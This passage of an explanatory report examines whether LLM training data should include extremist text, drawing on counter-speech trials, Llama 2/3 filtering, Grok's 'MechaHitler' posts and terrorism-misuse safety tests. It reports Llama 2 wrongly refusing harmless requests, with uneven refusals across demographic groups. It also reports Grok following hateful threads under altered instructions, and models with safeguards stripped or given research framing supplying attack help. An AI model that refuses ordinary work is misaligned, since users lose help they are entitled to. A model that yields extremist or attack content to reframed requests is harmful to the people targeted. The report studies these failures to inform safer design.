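The fixed warning was the only reply that significantly reduced hateful posts, by about one per user. Llama 3's empathetic replies made users significantly less likely to delete the original post. But the main analysis included 18 comparisons, and four had *p*-values below 0.05, the lowest being 0.022. Chance alone would produce about one such result, and none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

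VOX-Pol's *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech* reports the researchers' suggestion that users recognized the replies as AI-written and reacted badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed empathy messages, modelled on those from 2021, did almost as badly at getting users to delete their posts. Bär and colleagues also point to reports that X had become more hostile since the earlier experiments. If so, users there may have felt less pressure to delete a hateful post, whoever objected to it.

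An earlier trial in Poland had a better result on a different measure. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20%. This suggests that a reply can limit a post's audience, but not that it changes the writer's behavior.

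Longer conversations may do more than a single reply. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), volunteers talked with a chatbot that used one of several styles. In Britain, a role-play that put people in a refugee's position raised their support for helping refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than a chat about everyday life did. Correcting people's factual mistakes raised support by 1.1 points in Britain, which could be chance, and by 6.9 points in Kenya. In a separate British experiment with a follow-up two weeks later, the effects were weaker and not clearly distinguishable from zero.

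Those participants had volunteered for a study, and the first British group leaned slightly left, so someone posting racist abuse is likely to be harder to persuade. Still, the British result is a reason not to assume that the reply with the best facts will work best. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* also found, in more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, that plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they weren't factual. People chose their own replies, so other differences between the conversations could explain the pattern.

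Insults, however, seem to make matters worse. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* that toxic counter-speech made users more likely to remain hostile in the same discussion. A model that had learned a toxic style from Reddit could therefore do harm even when arguing against extremism.

### Does a model need extremist text to answer it?

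None of these experiments compared models pretrained with different amounts of extremist text, so the case for including such text to improve counter-speech is inferred from results on detection. The models that Longpre and colleagues pretrained on filtered text were worse at detection. A model that misses the hatred in a post can't answer it, and might respond to the neo-Nazi hiking invitation with ordinary hiking advice.

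The inference is weaker when a moderator or a glossary can supply the meaning, as Bonaldi and colleagues did for Mistral. The field experiments also give little reason to think a short public reply needs much knowledge of extremism. The 2021 empathy message names the group under attack but doesn't address anything the writer said, and Llama 3's tailored replies did no better than fixed ones. Knowledge of the ideology may matter more in a long conversation with someone who is drawn to it and can argue back.

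Researchers could test this with two models, one pretrained on data that includes extremist forums and one on data that leaves them out. They would fine-tune both on the same expert replies, then have each answer coded posts twice, once with the post alone and once with what it implies spelled out. If the model trained without the forums did worse only with the post alone, a glossary could make up for the missing text. If it did worse both times, the other model would have learned something from the forums about how to argue with their users.

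## What developers have chosen: Llama 2, Grok and Beam

Nobody appears to have run that comparison, but developers still have to decide what to train on. In 2023, Meta left toxic text in the training data for its Llama 2 models and explained why. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and its developer, xAI, blamed the instructions it had given the model. Reflection, which released its first model, Beam, in November 2026, appears to have filtered out sexual content and personal data but postponed filters for individual harms.

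### Meta's three reasons

*Llama 2* (2023) says Meta excluded some sites that hold a lot of personal information about private individuals but did no additional filtering. It gives three reasons for not filtering further: a model trained on unfiltered text is more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally erase demographic groups from the data, and a model that has seen toxic text needs fewer examples in later safety training.

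Other research supports the first two reasons. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data were worse at detecting toxicity, and the audits of C4 found that its word list removed a large share of the pages labelled African American English.

The third reason has much less evidence behind it. Meta cites three studies, including the two detoxification experiments from 2021, which measured the harm to minority dialects but not how many examples safety training needs. The other study, by Korbak and colleagues in 2023, found that labelling undesirable text during pretraining worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. That is closer to an argument against leaving correction until after pretraining. Meta also says it observed the effect it claims in its own work, but gives no figures.

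Meta tested how the amount of safety training affects a model. Its annotators first wrote a few thousand examples of safe answers. They then wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and chose the safest of several answers to each. Meta trained a second model to predict these choices and used that model's scores to train Llama 2. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

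Meta measured the effect of its safety examples by training six versions of the model, using between none and all of the roughly 100,000 safety examples and the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful answers. Safety improved with each increase and average helpfulness stayed about constant, according to scores from Meta's own models. But all six versions started from the same pretraining, so the experiment can't show that unfiltered text reduces the number of safety examples needed. To show that, Meta would have had to repeat the experiment on a model pretrained on filtered text.

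### How much toxic text Llama 2 saw

Meta estimated the toxicity of its English training data with HateBERT, the detector built from banned Reddit communities, after training the detector further on ToxiGen. About 0.2% of documents in a 10% sample scored 0.5 or more.

That figure probably misses many pages with some hateful text, because Meta scored each line separately and averaged the results. If ten lines of a 100-line forum thread are hateful and score 0.9, and the rest score 0.02, the average is about 0.11 and the thread counts as harmless. This matters especially for extremism, since much of the extremist and hateful text that Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma was in comments.

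Even 0.2% is a lot of text. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so if the toxic documents were of average length, they contained about four billion tokens.

Before safety training, between 21% and 26% of Llama 2's responses to ToxiGen prompts were toxic, depending on the model's size. Meta speculates that its light filtering may explain why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals. The rivals' scores are weak evidence either way. Falcon's developers used a blocklist that targeted adult sites more than hate. Their 7-billion-parameter model's output was toxic 14.5% of the time, compared with 23.4% for their 40-billion-parameter model. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of the four model families Meta compared at the 7-billion size.

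Post-training made a much bigger difference, cutting the largest Llama 2 model's toxic output from 24.6% to 0.01%. *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's paper on versions of Llama 2 adapted for programming, reports a similar fall, to effectively zero, after instruction training. A developer who only wants an assistant that rarely writes toxic text could reasonably conclude from these results that filtering isn't necessary.

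### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also reach a toxicity score of zero by avoiding a subject. Meta found that Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a far larger share of 210 harmless requests that contained alarming words. One was for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. Wrong refusals became more common with more safety training.

*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) found more serious problems with a different set of non-toxic prompts. The three chat models it tested, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, refused 19%, 17% and 35% of the prompts. It classed another 3%, 3% and 9% of the answers as harmful refusals, so the largest model declined about 44% of the prompts in total. Refusals also seemed more frequent for some demographic groups than for others.

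Meta left its data largely unfiltered partly to avoid erasing such groups. If its safety training made the model refuse to discuss them, users from those groups would have gained little from that choice. The study doesn't show whether filtering would have made the refusals better or worse, because Meta released no filtered version of Llama 2 for comparison.

### What Meta changed in Llama 3

Meta filtered its training data more heavily for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta removed sites likely to contain unsafe content, sites that ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and known adult sites. Meta also counted "dirty words" to catch adult sites that its blocklists had missed, citing the paper that introduced C4. C4's original rule was stricter and removed a page for a single match.

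The report doesn't say how much hateful or extremist text these filters removed, or whether Meta had changed its view of hate speech detection. Most of the description concerns adult content and personal data, so Llama 3 may still have been trained on a lot of politely worded extremism.

Meta also put more weight on protections around the model. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) describes Llama as one part of a larger system and pairs Llama 3 with a guardrail, Llama Guard 2. The guardrail lets a developer keep a model's knowledge of hateful text while blocking some of what it writes. But anyone who downloads Llama can run it without the guardrail.

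### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. These posts were openly extremist, whereas most of the evidence about Llama 2 concerns toxicity.

Four days later, xAI apologized and said the cause was an update to the code that prepares Grok's input, independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the update had given Grok old instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The company said it had identified them by experimenting with different parts of the instructions, but it did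 not publish the results.

If that account is right, the same model behaved differently under different instructions, so a change in pretraining can't explain the outburst. The outburst shows how easily instructions can override post-training. A developer could have filtered its corpus carefully and still caused trouble by telling the model to match the tone of neo-Nazis.

The model still had to be capable of writing the posts, and it presumably acquired much of that ability in pretraining. It is unclear whether a stricter filter would have removed it. The most heavily filtered model in the 2023 experiment could still write toxic text, and Grok had fresh examples to imitate in the threads on X. A model that had never seen a particular antisemitic joke could pick it up from an earlier post in the thread. The incident is therefore weak evidence both for and against filtering.

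Elon Musk, who founded xAI, blamed the training data more directly. In a post on X that July, he said he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through its instructions, and complained of too much "garbage" in the foundation model, the model underneath the chatbot. He said xAI would be far more selective about the data for a later version, instead of training on the entire internet.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the apology, since bad instructions can bring out tendencies that a model learned from bad data. But Musk was complaining about left-wing answers as well as Nazi ones, so he may not have meant extremist text by "garbage". Filtering for political balance is different from filtering for hatred, and could remove news reports and histories that a model needs to recognize propaganda.

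xAI could have tested Musk's explanation by giving the July 8 instructions, with the same threads, to two models that differed only in their pretraining data. If both had praised Hitler, more selective data would not have been enough.

### Beam's postponed filters

Beam is an open model for programming, reasoning and tasks that involve using software. It uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters at a time, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

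Filters for sexual content and personal data would remove little extremist text, because a neo-Nazi essay rarely contains either. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that one in 2,000 documents in Dolma was extremist or hateful. If the same were true of Beam's training data, and those documents were of average length, Beam would have trained on about 12 billion tokens of such text. The true figure may be much lower, because Reflection selected heavily for science, mathematics and code.

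A sexual content filter can still affect what a model learns about hatred, by removing harmless writing about the people extremists attack. C4's word list removed pages about same-sex marriage along with pornography. Beam's filter may have made similar mistakes, depending on which classifier and threshold Reflection used and whether Reflection checked how much writing about each group was removed.

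One reason to postpone a filter for extremism is that even large models often confuse extremist documents with news about extremism, as Mattheis found in Dolma. A hasty filter could therefore remove the text that explains codes such as 88. Another is that programming and reasoning don't require knowledge of neo-Nazi forums, so Reflection had less need than a moderation company to examine that part of its data. But any filter Reflection adds now can protect only its next model.

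In the meantime, Beam relies on post-training. Averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says that among the open models with the best trade-offs between these two rates, no other model refused or redirected more harmful requests. About one harmful request in nine still got through, and nearly one harmless request in five did not get a compliant answer.

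These averages could hide a poor result on extremism. The report's safety chapter has headings for biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and child safety, but none for terrorism or hate. The broader tests of conversations may include both. Even a separate score for extremism wouldn't show the effect of the filters without a version of Beam trained on different data to compare it with.

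### What outsiders can't check

Most developers don't publish their filters, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found when they reviewed 55 technical reports. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI says only that it used procedures such as deduplication and classification to make its training data safe and of good quality. A reader can't tell what the classifiers screened for, how much text they removed or whose text it was.

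This makes it very hard for outsiders to connect a model's behavior to its data. Suppose one company's chatbot recognizes the neo-Nazi hiking invitation and another's doesn't. The first may have trained on more extremist posts or on more articles about hate symbols. It may also be larger or newer, have had better post-training, or have a glossary in its instructions. Without the training data or the developers' own comparisons, a researcher can't tell which of these explains the difference.

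Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed only because Google had published how it built the dataset. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Llama 3 without knowing which sites Meta ranked as harmful.

Companies have some reasons for secrecy. A published blocklist could direct people to extremist sites, and an exact threshold could help propagandists write text that passes the filter. But a developer could still report the share of text removed, the error rates by dialect and topic, and the results of a small model trained without the filter.

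### A terrorism test of more than 130 models

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tests finished models without needing to know how they were trained. In October 2026, it reported that three in five of the more than 130 models it tested had failed its safety test. The test used hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make, some of which began by stating that the user was a terrorist. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

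The second condition is strict. A model that gave such an answer to only one in every 200 mass-casualty requests would have a 63% chance of failing a test that included 200 of them. That may be a sensible standard for bomb instructions, where one complete answer can do harm, but a model that fails may still refuse nearly every request.

The test also included models that other people had modified to stop them from refusing, and all of these failed. The failure rate among unmodified models must therefore have been below 60%. If, for example, 30 of the 130 models had been modified, the other 100 would account for 48 of the 78 failures, a rate of 48%.

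Tech Against Terrorism had described its method in more detail after a pilot in July. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts, all single questions in English with no follow-up. The prompts covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organization's list. About a third of the responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. Models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

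Neither round can show whether a failure came from the training data or from post-training. A model that gives a dangerous answer must have had the knowledge and also failed to refuse, so the developer could have prevented the answer at either stage. A safe answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have refused or may not have known enough to help. To separate the stages, researchers would need models with the same post-training but different training data, or the same data but different post-training.

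A few comparisons within single models do isolate the effect of what happened after pretraining. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after someone had removed its safeguards. Both versions had the same pretraining data, so the original's high score came from refusing, not from a lack of knowledge. Despite Meta's data filters, the model could still give detailed answers on attacks, terrorist financing and radicalization.

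Wording had a similar effect in the pilot. Models complied 17% of the time when the stated purpose of a request was to cause harm and 42% of the time when it was research, though the technical content and the models' knowledge were the same. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by the organization's director, attributes this to safety training that gives a model two conflicting aims, helping legitimate researchers and refusing malicious users. Moderators who explain why they are asking about a code benefit from the same flexibility, so they would lose some help if a developer removed it.

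The pilot also found that refusal rates varied widely by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. The cause could be uneven refusal training, filters that removed more material on explosives, or both. The article favors the first explanation and suggests that developers prepared for the questions they expected.

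Much of this knowledge doesn't come from extremist text. According to the article, a model that can reason like a chemist will understand explosives. Deleting every manifesto from a corpus would still leave the chemistry textbooks, so the test is better evidence about general knowledge and refusal than about whether developers should train on propaganda.

The test also provides little evidence about how models handle coded or friendly recruitment. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) warn that many existing safeguards screen for obvious names, slogans and prompts, or a few explicit harms such as weapons and attack planning. They recommend that developers test for the language and symbols of particular movements and publish the results with each model. For neo-Nazis, such a test could include a request for the hiking invitation,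 which mentions no weapon and contains no slogan that a stranger would notice.
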